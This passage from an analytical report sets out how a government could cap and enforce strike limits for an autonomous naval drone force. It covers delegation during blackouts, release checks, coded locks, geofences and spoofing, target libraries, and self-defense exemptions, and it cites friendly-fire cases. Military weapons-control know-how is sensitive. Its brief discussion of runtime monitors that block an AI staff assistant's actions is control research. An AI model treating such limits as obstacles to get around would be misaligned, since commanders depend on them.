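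| Scope | Major attacks only, with limits on targets | 2 strikes, only on launchers of a listed type, none within 50 km of a nuclear site | The count and the distance well, the launcher's type less well |
| Expiry | When contact is possible again | When contact returns or after 2 hours, whichever comes first | Both, if its clock is sound |
| Authentication | Approved procedures to confirm a nuclear attack | A signed delegation, and two kinds of sensor that agree on the launch | The signature well, the launch only partly |
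| Report | At once, to the president (1957 draft) | A log of each strike, sent as soon as a link works | That it sent the log, but not that anyone read it |

Expiry needs a time limit because an opponent can prevent contact from being restored. The software should measure the two hours with its own clock, since someone who can fake satellite signals can also fake the time those signals carry.

Authentication involves checking both who sent an order and whether the reported attack is real. Software can check a cryptographic signature in a fraction of a second to prove that the order came from the person who holds the key, but this doesn't prove that the attack is real. A second sensor helps with that only if it fails for different reasons than the first. At Tehran, a second screen fed by the same misaligned launcher would have shown the same false approach.

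The trigger is the weakest condition. Software can establish that no message has arrived, but silence doesn't show what the approver would have wanted, which is what a delegation is meant to carry out. The force cannot distinguish an approver who is dead from one who received the request and was about to refuse it.

### An officer can refuse

Every delegation described here, except perhaps an automatic Perimeter, gave authority to a person. Eisenhower relied on this. He trusted his commanders not to overstep, and he wanted them to grasp the spirit of their instructions because he knew the wording couldn't cover everything. Software can act only on the wording or on whatever its developers managed to train into it.

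A person can also decline to use authority, or delay. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59, which had lost contact with Moscow and carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer aboard, later said that the exhausted captain ordered the torpedo made ready and that another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped calm him. Others who served in the submarines have questioned parts of his account. On September 11, the officers who did not relay the shootdown order also hesitated. No hijacked plane was still flying, so their hesitation did no harm and may have saved an innocent crew.

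But people can also be less cautious than the rule, as the operator at Tehran was when he fired without permission. Software that required a valid order to launch would not have fired, however alarming the screen looked. Whether human discretion makes a delegation safer or more dangerous therefore depends on whether the person is more or less cautious than the rule, and nobody has counted how often each happens.

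The precedents support having software withhold fire when no approval arrives, because that requires no discretion. They only weakly support letting software release strikes, because in each case the government was trusting a particular officer's judgment about an unforeseen situation. A government that wants someone to be able to act during a communications blackout should first look for a person closer to the force.

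There has to be a list of substitute approvers, and it has to match the law. According to notes from a White House meeting in March 1964, the defense secretary was next in line if the president was unreachable and the vice presidency was vacant, as it was then. Burr points out that by law the Speaker of the House came next. For the strait force, the last substitute on the list might be an officer on a ship within range of a short, narrow radio beam that is hard to jam.

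The rule for lost contact could then be:

1. The force tries every link for ten minutes, and then each substitute on the list.
2. If nobody answers, it holds every action that needs approval. Any cross-border strikes left in its allowance also wait, because nobody would see a mistake.
3. After two hours without contact, it withdraws along a preset route on its own side of the border.
4. A delegation to strike stays switched off unless the defense minister signs one for a named operation, with an end date.

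The second step is stricter than the ordinary cap, and a government that expects constant jamming may find it too restrictive. Such a government could instead leave one strike available, provided that the whole force shares it and each boat that loses contact with the others doesn't get its own.

Requests that piled up while no approver could be reached should lapse when contact returns. Otherwise the approver would have to work through them all at once, including some about launchers that had probably driven away hours earlier.

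## Enforcing the limits in software

The strait force's rule, including its default for a blackout, works only if something on each craft can stop a missile launch. This is the job of a release check, a small program or circuit that compares each proposed strike with the rule and blocks any strike the rule does not allow.

### From a proposed strike to a launch

Suppose a drone over the strait spots a vehicle on the far shore. A strike on it would go through six steps:

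1. Sensors track the vehicle and estimate its position.
2. Recognition software assigns it a type, such as "missile launcher".
3. Planning software proposes a strike, with a weapon and an aim point.
4. The release check tests the proposal against the cap.
5. The fire-control computer arms the weapon and signals the launcher.
6. The launcher releases the weapon.

The check belongs outside the planning software, so that an update can't remove the counter, as one did at Knight Capital. In *GURU* (2026), a design for automating engineering and operations, a learned model proposes an action, and a separate rules engine tests it against hard limits before it can reach an actuator, the part that moves something. A company that sells a military its AI model can also change how the model behaves in an update, so Wei and Shu (2026) argue in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* that the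 state should own the limits, the authorization and the logs, and treat the model as a replaceable part. They don't test this design.

A separate check is still useless if commands can bypass it. A craft might also accept a fire command from an operator's console, a maintenance laptop or an automatic missile-defense mode, and strikes launched by those routes would go uncounted. New routes can also appear later. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that the set of tools and platforms such a system can use may grow after certification. The surest remedy is to design the launcher to fire only when it receives a signed permit. If only the release check can sign permits, fire commands from any new console must also go through that check.

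The permit has to identify the target precisely. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a proposed standard for high-risk AI actions, warns that two well-designed systems may still differ on which object someone authorized. If a permit covers "track 17", and the tracking software loses the vehicle behind a hill and gives its number to a bus, the permit then covers the bus. A safer permit would state the coordinates, the weapon and an expiry time perhaps 30 seconds away.

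*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) specifies a similar check that can allow an action, require review or deny it. The paper does not build the check. For the strait force, the check would allow a second cross-border strike, send a fifth to the approver, and deny a strike on a listed hospital.

The check should log a strike before the launch. If it logged the strike afterwards, a restart in between could leave the count at 3 after a fourth strike. Logging early may count a launch that then fails, which uses up a permitted strike but can't allow an extra one. The log should record each check's inputs, rule version and result, and should survive a loss of power. Each craft should also send copies of its log to the others in case it sinks.

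*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos et al., 2026) describes a monitor placed between a military staff assistant, built on a language model, and the systems it acts on. The monitor cites the clause that forbids each action it blocks. In four out of five simulated episodes in which it blocked an action, the assistant still reached an outcome that complied with the rules. This suggests that blocking one action need not ruin a mission, although a staff assistant is very different from a missile boat.

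If the check crashes, the launcher gets no permit and does not fire. This is the right default for cross-border strikes, but all 60 craft run the same check, so one bug could stop the whole force from firing. Wei and Shu accept that failing this way may be safer, but call such a system brittle if it has no fallback. One fallback would be a second, simpler check, written by a different team and limited to defensive fire.

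### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

The United States has built this kind of gate into nuclear weapons since the 1960s. The gate, called a permissive action link, is a lock that prevents a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in European NATO countries. The crews who handled the weapons did not hold the codes, so a unit that seized a weapon could not simply use it. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes.

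The lock is a good model for the last gate because it is part of the weapon, starts out locked, and separates the people who hold the weapon from the people who can permit its use. But it controls much less than a cap does, because once someone has entered the code, the lock doesn't affect where the weapon goes or how many others follow. The conditions in the strait force's rule are closer to a different safety device, which keeps a warhead from arming until it senses the acceleration or fall that a real delivery would produce.

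A lock also depends on how its codes are handled. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had for years set the codes for Minuteman missiles to all zeros to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force denies this. Whoever is right, commanders who expect a lock to slow them down have a motive to weaken it, including in the strait.

The strait force can't lock every missile, because it is allowed four strikes without approval. It could treat that allowance as four single-use codes. The check would use up one code for each cross-border strike, and the approver would issue another for a fifth. A launcher can easily reject a code it has already accepted, but software can copy a code, and a second launcher that has lost contact with the first can't detect that the code has been used.

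### Geofences

A geofence is a software boundary that permits or forbids an action depending on location. To apply one, a craft first needs its own position, which a satellite-navigation receiver calculates from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. The craft stores the boundary as a center and radius for a circle, or as a list of corners for a polygon.

For a circle, the software can find the distance *d* to the center with the haversine formula,

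*d* = 2*R* × arcsin √(sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ × cos φ₂ × sin²(Δλ/2)),

where *R* is the Earth's radius, φ₁ and φ₂ are the two latitudes, and Δφ and Δλ are the differences in latitude and longitude. For a polygon, such as a national border, it can draw an imaginary line outward from the point and count how often the line crosses the boundary. An odd number means the point is inside.

Even an accurate geofence needs a margin because position data arrives late. *GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* (2026) describes a low-cost system that detects a boundary with the haversine formula and enforces it by jamming the drone. Its position error was under 2 meters, but it took 1.033 seconds to respond, nearly all of which was waiting for a receiver that updates once a second. In that time, a drone flying at 50 meters a second, the highest speed simulated,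 travels about 52 meters, and a missile flying at 250 meters a second would travel about 258 meters.

The strait force's limits depend on where a weapon lands rather than where the craft is. To locate a target, the software has to add the target's range and bearing to the craft's position. An error of half a degree in the bearing misplaces a target 20 km away by about 175 meters, and the rule's allowance for error, *e*, should include this error. A missile that searches for its own target after launch also needs its own fence, since the launcher can no longer hold it back.

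*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) explains that jamming drowns satellite signals in noise so that the receiver can't find a position, whereas spoofing makes it report a false one. Software can easily detect that it has no position and hold its strikes. Most off-the-shelf drones respond to losing their position more crudely, by hovering or returning home.

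Spoofing is more dangerous because nothing seems to be wrong. If an opponent shifts the force's apparent position 3 km back from the border, a target 2 km inside the neighboring state appears to be 1 km inside friendly territory. The force could then strike it without approval, and the strike would not count against its allowance. A shift the other way would make targets on the force's own side look foreign, so strikes on them would use up the allowance.

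An inertial unit, which tracks a craft's turns and accelerations, can check the satellite position because it does not rely on radio signals. Its error grows over time, by roughly 2 km an hour in the units airliners carry. After an hour without trustworthy satellite signals, *e* should grow by 2 km, and the 50 km nuclear perimeter should become 52 km. An opponent could still shift the reported position slowly enough to stay within the expected drift. Cameras can help over land by tracking features on the ground, but open water has few fixed features to track.

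The map can also be wrong without any attack. A front line may move in an afternoon, and a ship with a reactor aboard is a mobile nuclear site. A craft out of contact has only the map it left with. As with protected sites, the software may add restrictions but not remove them. Until an officer signs the new border, the craft should treat land as foreign if either the old map or the new one shows it that way.

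### Weapons with a built-in search area

Armed forces limited where autonomous weapons could operate long before satellite navigation. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) describes three American examples, including CAPTOR, a torpedo in a capsule that the Navy fielded in 1979. CAPTOR listened for submarines and ignored surface ships. An anchor held it in deep water, which in effect limited the area it could attack.

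The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the Navy never used in combat, flew to where a ship had been and then searched the area the ship could have reached since the launch. A ship moving at 30 knots can travel about 28 km during a half-hour flight, so the missile would have to search about 2,400 square kilometers.

The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) could fly 113 km, search about 160 square kilometers and destroy anything that matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. According to CNAS, leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially as the search area or duration grew. A data link would have let an operator review targets, but it would have added cost and given an enemy another weakness to attack.

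Each of these weapons could make only one attack, so none needed a counter. They depended on what else was likely to be in the area. CAPTOR lay in deep water where there were no civilian objects, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) treats control of the environment, such as keeping civilians out, as a separate measure from limits on the weapon's targets, area and duration. The strait force has little such control because cargo ships pass through the area every day.

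### A fence that its maker removed

The Chinese drone maker DJI ran a civilian geofence from 2013, starting with zones around airports. Fortune (2015) describes an updated version in which the drone compared its position with a map of no-fly zones and refused to enter them, but users with verified accounts could unlock some zones themselves. As with Citigroup's soft limits, the person who wanted to go ahead could also give permission.

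On January 13, 2025, DJI stopped blocking drone flights in no-fly zones in the United States. Its apps replaced the company's own zones with official Federal Aviation Administration data, and the former no-fly zones became "Enhanced Warning Zones" (DJI, 2025). The heise online article *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* dates the same change in Britain, France, Germany and Belgium to January 2024 and notes that the geofencing had been voluntary. DJI said the change was meant to follow regulators and give customers "greater control".

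Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) reports that a small DJI drone damaged the wing of a plane fighting wildfires in Los Angeles the week before DJI removed its geofence in the US. The geofence was still in place and did not prevent the collision, so its removal was not the cause.

DJI built its geofence to stop careless flying, so its record is weak evidence of how a fence would hold up against an enemy. It is better evidence that it matters who controls the boundary, because DJI was able to withdraw the fence for most of its American customers at once with an update. The strait force's government should therefore hold the key that authorizes changes to the map, and the craft should reject any update not signed with that key.

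### Target libraries

A target library is the stored set of target types a weapon is allowed to recognize and attack. The weapon's software measures an object's shape, heat, sound or radar echo and scores how closely the result matches the pattern for each type. If the best score is above a threshold, the software declares a match. Newer systems learn their patterns from example images. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that Ukraine's Bumblebee drones, from former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, use AI to pick out a target from a stored database and guide the drone to it, with or without a pilot.

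CNAS states that a weapon will not attack a potential target that is not in its library, but this holds only if the software can detect that the object is missing from the library. A truck with a crane folded along its back looks much like a missile launcher, so the software may give it a high score as a launcher, and the weapon acts on that score. Some recognition software makes this worse because its scores for the types in the library must add up to 100 percent. If those types are "launcher", "tank" and "radar", the software has to classify a crane truck as one of them. A drafter can reduce the problem by requiring the library to include crane trucks, buses and ambulances as types the force may never attack, and by holding any strike on an object whose highest score is low.

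False matches also become more likely the longer a weapon searches. If each harmless object it examines has a one in 1,000 chance of being mistaken for a listed type, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one false match is 39 percent after 500 objects and 63 percent after 1,000. This is a good reason to worry about a larger search area, as the Pentagon did with LOCAAS.

An object can also be hit because it is next to a listed one. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously* (2026) that the Zaporizhzhia drone, sent against propane tanks, failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. Its operators had "selected a target category, not a victim".

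Decoys work by matching the patterns stored in the library. An inflatable launcher with a heater inside may score as well as a real one, and an opponent who knows the patterns can build a better decoy. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators found the recognition software in the Zaporizhzhia wreckage unencrypted and still readable. The strait force should expect to lose drones over enemy territory, so it should encrypt their libraries.

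Captured equipment is a different problem, because a library identifies an object's type, not its owner. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks, and each has captured some of the other's. In the strait, the two coast guards might have bought the same model of patrol boat.

Updates can introduce errors as well. When developers retrain recognition software to add a type, its scores for older types may change. Software retrained to spot a new launcher, for example, may start to mistake fuel trucks for an older one. After each update, the developers should retest every type, and no craft should use the new version until all 60 have it. The force should also keep the list of types the software can recognize separate from the list it may attack. Otherwise, a routine update that added a type would bypass the ban on new target classes.

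### Ukraine's test of drones that attacked whatever they found

In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy described a 2024 trial that used almost no target library. Ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, then switched to what he called "Terminator mode". InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that in this mode the software was meant to find and attack any target in a set area. AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying that "everything that will be found there in this particular area will be dead".

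The drones had no video feed or other link. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), people later flew other drones over the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the trial. A Ukrainian commander said his own pilots use only semi-autonomous systems. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukraine bans fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack, though officials were discussing whether to relax the ban.

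All of this comes from one man who makes drones for a living. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) rightly adds "if confirmed". Nobody has published what the software counted as a target, or how it would have treated a medic, a farmer or a Ukrainian soldier.

If the account is accurate, the drones had a geofence and a physical limit of ten attacks, but no restriction on target type and no record of what happened. The search afterwards accounted for three targets at most, and without video nobody can say where the other drones went or what they hit. A one-way drone normally destroys its own log when it explodes, so a cap on such drones has to count launches at the base, and any later review will depend on someone inspecting the strike sites.

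### One count for sixty craft

A limit on a single craft requires only a counter in that craft, but the strait force's limit needs a shared count. While the links work, one computer can keep the count, and each craft has to reserve a strike before launching. If craft only read the count, two could see that one strike was left and both fire.

Suppose jamming splits the force into five isolated groups of 12 before it has made any cross-border strikes. Each group's last message shows 4 strikes remaining, so together the groups can make 20.

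| How the craft share the limit | Most strikes by the five groups | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Each group relies on the last count it received | 20 | The force can exceed its cap fivefold |
| The commander divides the 4 strikes in advance | 4 | At least one group has none |
| Only a group with more than half the craft may strike | 0 | No group of 12 qualifies |
| One named craft holds all 4 strikes | 4 | Four groups have none |

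Better programming can't remove this dilemma. In 2002 the computer scientists Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved that when a network splits, a shared record can't both stay consistent and answer every request. A bank faces the same choice when a cash machine loses its connection, and may let the machine pay out small sums and accept occasional overdrafts. A government can't reverse a fifth missile strike, so it should prefer a method that leaves some groups unable to fire.

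Dividing the strikes in advance is probably the most useful of the methods that keep to the limit, since up to four groups can still act. Requiring a majority works well when a few boats drop out but badly after heavy losses. If 30 of the 60 boats sink, the survivors can never form a majority of the original force.

If the strikes are divided among boats and one boat goes silent, headquarters may assume it has sunk and give its strike to another. The silent boat may still be afloat and use the strike too. Each permit should therefore expire after a set time, say two hours. Headquarters can then safely reissue it, provided that its clock and the boat's agree. When the groups regain contact, they should merge their logs before anyone launches again.

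These problems do not arise if the force withholds all cross-border strikes during a blackout. A government that wants to keep one strike available can assign it to one named craft before the mission.

### What works without a link

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes putting the check on dedicated hardware in each machine. Its fictional rescue drone tests every maneuver against stored clauses whether or not it has a link, and sends its records back when contact returns. For military missions out of contact, the proposal lists limits on area, period and target class, and the machine's authority lapses when it reaches them. The paper also suggests ceilings for a whole group of machines, which are harder to apply once the group has split up.

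For the strait force, the limits divide as follows:

| Limit | Can a craft enforce it offline? | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes by one craft | Yes | A counter that resets |
| Length of the mission | Yes | A false clock |
| Border and nuclear perimeter | Yes, with a margin that grows over time | Spoofing, an old map |
| Permitted target types | Yes, as far as it can recognize them | Lookalikes, decoys, captured equipment |
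| First use of a weapon or in a district | Yes, but it may hold strikes the approver has already cleared for others | A lost log |
| Strikes by the whole force | Only if the commander has divided them in advance | Copied permits |
| Approval of a fifth strike | No | Jamming |
| Recall, or a new restriction | No | Jamming |

A craft can apply any limit offline if the limit depends only on the craft's own actions and on information loaded before launch. It needs a link to apply limits that depend on what other craft have done or what a person has decided since launch. A commander who discovers an error during a blackout therefore can't tighten the cap on craft that are about to repeat it. Short expiry times are the only protection, because they withdraw permission without anyone sending a message.

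### What a proof can establish

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a stated property for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. For the release check, a suitable property would be "the check never signs a permit for a cross-border strike if its log contains four such strikes in the last six hours and no approval".

Such proofs are practical for small programs. In 2009 a team in Australia completed one for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. The proof ran to around 200,000 lines. In a later program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, hackers who were given control of one part of an uncrewed helicopter's computer could not break through seL4 to the flight controls. Nobody could prove as much about the planning software, which is a strong reason to keep the release check small and separate from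 it.

Engineers can do most of this work in advance. In one approach Richard and colleagues describe, engineers verify the policy before deployment, so the software only has to check each action against it during the mission. Richard and colleagues recommend such methods for properties of the envelope, the outer limits on what a system may do. A mission goal in ordinary language, such as "defend the strait without starting a war", is too vague to prove anything about.

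Proof tools can also find mistakes in the rule itself. *GURU* uses an automated solver where several limits interact. Engineers could use a similar solver to check whether any strike can pass every condition and still land within 50 km of a listed nuclear site. If the software accepted a negative number for the error allowance, the solver would find that a strike 49 km away passes when *e* is −2, because 49 + 2 is more than 50.

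The proof assumes the inputs are correct. It can show that the check holds every strike on a target labeled "early-warning radar", but not that the label is right, the list of nuclear sites is complete, or the position is genuine. It also doesn't cover the launcher's wiring, so someone still has to inspect the hardware for a way to release a weapon that bypasses the check.

A force-wide limit is harder to prove than a limit on one craft, because the proof has to cover what the craft do when messages about the shared count arrive late, twice or not at all. If the commander has divided the 4 strikes among the craft in advance, engineers can prove separately that each craft keeps to its share, then add up the shares.

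## Exempting self-defense without emptying the cap

A release check that can hold back a strike across the border can also hold back a shot at an incoming missile. The strongest objection to action caps is that an enemy can send more weapons than the cap allows the defender to shoot at.

Suppose 120 drones reach the strait over 10 minutes, and each shot at one succeeds 90 percent of the time. A defense that can fire 15 times a minute engages every drone once, destroys 108 and lets 12 through. Under a cap of 5 shots a minute, it fires 50 times, destroys 45 and lets 75 through. For *N* attackers, *r* shots a minute, *T* minutes and a success rate of *p*, the expected number that get through is

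*N* − *p* × min(*N*, *r* × *T*).

The comparison makes the cap look slightly better than it is, because the faster defense has time for 30 more shots. If it can use them on the 12 drones it missed, only about one gets through.

The strait force's limit of 4 strikes in 6 hours applies only to weapons sent across the border, so the force could fire at drones over its own water without using up the limit. Other parts of its rule would still restrict its defensive fire. The 50 km perimeter covers every engagement, including a shot at a missile that passes near a nuclear site, and the first-use condition would hold the first shot at an unfamiliar type of drone. The rule therefore needs a self-defense exemption, a clause that lets a force respond to an attack on itself without the response counting against the cap.

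### Attacks on this scale

Saturation attacks, which send more weapons at once than a defense can handle, have grown quickly. On April 13 and 14, 2024, Iran launched 170 drones, at least 30 cruise missiles and more than 120 ballistic missiles at Israel, according to USIP's *Iran's Unprecedented Attack on Israel*. Israel said that it and its partners stopped 99 percent of them. Axios' *How Israel's high-tech defenses beat back Iran's drone and missile barrage* (2024) reports that some analysts thought Iran sent the slow drones to exhaust the defenses before its faster missiles arrived.

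Reports on three later attacks give both the number of weapons launched and the number stopped. Deccan Chronicle's *Russia Launches Record 805 Drones in Massive Overnight Attack on Ukraine* covers the largest attack of 2025. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, gives figures for the first four days of Iran's attacks on the United Arab Emirates. L'Orient Today's *Russia unleashes heaviest wartime drone assault on Ukraine, hits Kyiv* (2026) covers the second half of a two-day attack in May.

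| Attack | Drones sent | Drones stopped | Missiles sent | Missiles stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran on Israel, April 13–14, 2024 | 170 | Nearly all | At least 150 | Nearly all |
| Russia on Ukraine, September 6–7, 2025 | 805 | 747 | 13 | 4 |
| Iran on the UAE, February 28–March 3, 2026 | 812 | 755 | 194 | 180, and 13 fell in the sea |
| Russia on Ukraine, night of May 13–14, 2026 | About 675 | 652 | 56 | 41 |

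All of these figures come from the defenders, who have an interest in appearing competent. Ukraine's figures also include drones it jammed. Russia has reported even larger attacks by Ukraine, including one on the night of November 16–17, 2026, in which it said it destroyed 1,441 drones (Owl Insight, *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*, 2026). Meduza's *Ukraine sends 992 drones at Russia in a single day* (2026) notes that Russia's Defense Ministry reports only the drones it intercepts, so nobody can calculate from its figures how many got through.

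In the last three attacks, defenders stopped between 93 and 97 percent of the drones, close to the 90 percent in the example. But the drones in the example arrive much faster than the real attacks averaged. Kyiv Post's *Russia Hits Ukraine With Record 1,400+ Drones Amid Renewed Peace Push* counts 753 drones over ten and a half hours on May 13, or about 1.2 a minute across the whole country, while the strait faces 12 a minute in one place. A cap of 5 shots a minute could have kept up with the May 13 average.

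But attackers don't spread their weapons evenly. Of the 186 ballistic missiles that the UAE detected by March 3, 137 came on the first day, according to Aletihad's *UAE air defences intercept 137 missiles, 209 drones* (2026). Drafters need to know how many weapons reached one site in one minute, but public counts rarely show this. Even without that figure, any cap low enough to restrain strikes would clearly be too low for defense. At the average pace of May 13, about 430 drones would arrive in six hours, and a force with 4 shots could stop almost none of them.

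### Stocks also limit fire

A defense without a cap still has a limited number of interceptors, *M*, so the number of shots is min(*N*, *r* × *T*, *M*). A force with 50 interceptors would let the same 75 drones through no matter how fast it could fire.

This limit became serious in 2026. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated that by late July the United States had 759 to 827 Patriot interceptors left, about a third of its prewar stock (Korte, 2026). THAAD, which stops ballistic missiles at greater heights, had 234 to 278 interceptors left, down from 452. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the UN, said the military had everything it needed. By March 31, the UAE alone had engaged 433 Iranian ballistic missiles (Janes, 2026). At two interceptors per missile, a similar month would take 866, more than all the Patriots the United States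 had left in July.

Interceptors are slow to replace. According to CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory*, the Pentagon bought an average of nearly 270 of the newest Patriot interceptors a year from 2015 to 2024. At that pace, replacing those the war had used by July would take more than five years, though the Army has since signed a seven-year, $58 billion contract to speed up production. The shortage has also affected Ukraine, where Russia has fired ballistic missiles to exploit the lack of Patriots, according to Michigan Public's *Russian attack on Ukraine kills at least 14* (2026).

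An attacker can drain a defender's stock of interceptors cheaply. Korte puts the cost of an Iranian Shahed-136 drone at about $50,000 and a Patriot interceptor at about $4 million, so firing one Patriot at each of the 120 drones would cost the defender about $480 million, against about $6 million for the attacker. In *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, Park explains that analysts at CSIS warn low stocks may force the United States and its partners to take more risks with interceptions.

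Specifying which incoming weapons to let through is a better way to save interceptors than capping defensive shots. Israel's Iron Dome, for example, doesn't fire at rockets that it predicts will land on empty ground. The strait force could ignore drones heading for open water, and even let one hit an uncrewed boat if it needed its last interceptor to protect a ferry.

### What the law protects

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's "inherent right" of self-defense if an armed attack occurs, until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures. The state must report its actions to the Council, and customary law requires its response to be necessary and proportionate.

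In 2003 the International Court of Justice applied those tests to a case similar to the one in the strait. In April 1988 a mine badly damaged an American frigate in the Persian Gulf without killing anyone, and four days later the US Navy attacked two Iranian oil platform complexes. The court found that the evidence did not establish that Iran had laid the mine, and that the American operation was out of proportion to the damage to one ship. It still rejected Iran's claim for compensation, which rested on a trade treaty. Shooting down an incoming missile almost never raises the questions about who was to blame and how much force was justified that arise when a navy attacks a platform days after an explosion.

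Under the American standing rules of engagement, a commander has the right and the obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Lawyers disagree about whether this right of unit self-defense derives from the state's right or exists independently. Either way, a cap that stopped a crewed ship from shooting at an incoming missile would conflict with the rules its captain already follows.

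An uncrewed boat has no one aboard to protect. A state may still defend it as property but can also choose to lose the boat, so the drafter of a cap for an uncrewed force has more room than the captain of a destroyer.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest published version of Directive 3000.09, exempts some defensive systems from review by senior officials, but not from limits on their use. The 2012 version exempted only systems defending crewed bases and platforms. The 2023 version added the defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this change makes it easier to develop armed robots.

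The clause for crewed ships and bases covers systems for "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks", while the clause for uncrewed craft refers only to "defending" them. Both limit the system to "materiel targets", meaning equipment and not people. Destroying an unoccupied launcher on the far shore could arguably count as defending an uncrewed boat, but not as intercepting an attack. A drafter should therefore copy the wording for crewed ships, even for a force with no crews.

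Both clauses also require an operator to supervise the system. The strait force has no operator during a blackout, so its government should not assume that a similar exemption would allow the force to keep intercepting missiles then.

### How automatic defenses decide to fire

Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, links a powerful radar to the ship's missiles. Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) describes how officers program it with if-then rules called doctrine. For example, they might program it to engage any object that comes within a certain range, travels above a certain speed and below a certain height, and lacks a friendly identification code. In manual and semi-automatic modes, a person decides on each shot. In Auto-Special mode, Aegis fires at whatever matches the doctrine unless someone stops it. A switch with a physical key can block all missile launches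 in any mode.

Patriot works similarly. Its software uses the speed, height and flight path of each radar track to label it as an aircraft or a kind of missile. In semi-automatic mode, it recommends a shot for the operator to approve. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator intervenes.

Close-in guns are a ship's last defense and leave the least time to respond. The Phalanx gun on many warships uses its own radar to look for objects on course to hit the ship, and can open fire by itself within a couple of kilometers. Later versions fire 4,500 rounds a minute, so a full drum of about 1,550 rounds lasts roughly 20 seconds. Counting launches, as the strait force does, makes no sense for such a gun, so the log should record each burst as one shot.

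In all of these modes, people decide in advance which objects the system may shoot at. Even officers who work in the field sometimes misunderstand this. In 2021 a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office said that policy required a person to authorize each engagement, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* responds, "He is simply wrong." An automatic mode is in effect a standing approval for a narrow set of shots, and a self-defense exemption should be the same.

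### When the defender is wrong

Defensive fire has killed hundreds of people who were not attacking anyone. On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz and had followed them into Iranian waters. Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military jets also used, and flew toward the ship. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter, and some of them reported that it was descending toward them. The airliner's pilots did not answer the crew's radio warnings. About seven minutes after takeoff, the ship's captain shot the airliner down with two missiles.

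Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner climbing steadily, but people under fire misread the data, so the case is not evidence that automatic defenses are worse than crews. Still, an exemption for any aircraft that approaches and does not answer would have covered this shot, which shows how much a loose definition of defense can allow.

The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 went wrong differently, because both times the system had labeled a jet as a missile. On March 23 a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. British investigators found that the criteria for this label were too broad, that the jet's identification equipment had probably failed, and that the battery lacked full communications with its headquarters. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide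 and followed their self-defense rules. On April 2 another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist.

The Army credited Patriots with destroying nine Iraqi missiles in that war, but they also shot down two friendly jets. Friendly jets were a large share of the total partly because Iraq fired few missiles while allied aircraft flew thousands of missions in the same airspace.

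The same mistake happened on December 22, 2024, when the American cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a Navy F/A-18 during a Houthi attack. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, people on the ship had mistaken the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. Seck reports that the cruiser narrowly missed a second jet.

CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defenses mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es on March 1, 2026, while Iran was attacking. This more recent case is a poor guide to automatic defenses because a Kuwaiti fighter may have fired the missiles, according to later reports cited in AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*.

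Even an exemption limited to incoming missiles would have allowed the shots at the Tornado, the F/A-18 in Iraq and the jet near the *Gettysburg*, because the defenders or their software misidentified each aircraft as a missile. The exemption therefore works only as well as the software can tell a missile from a jet.

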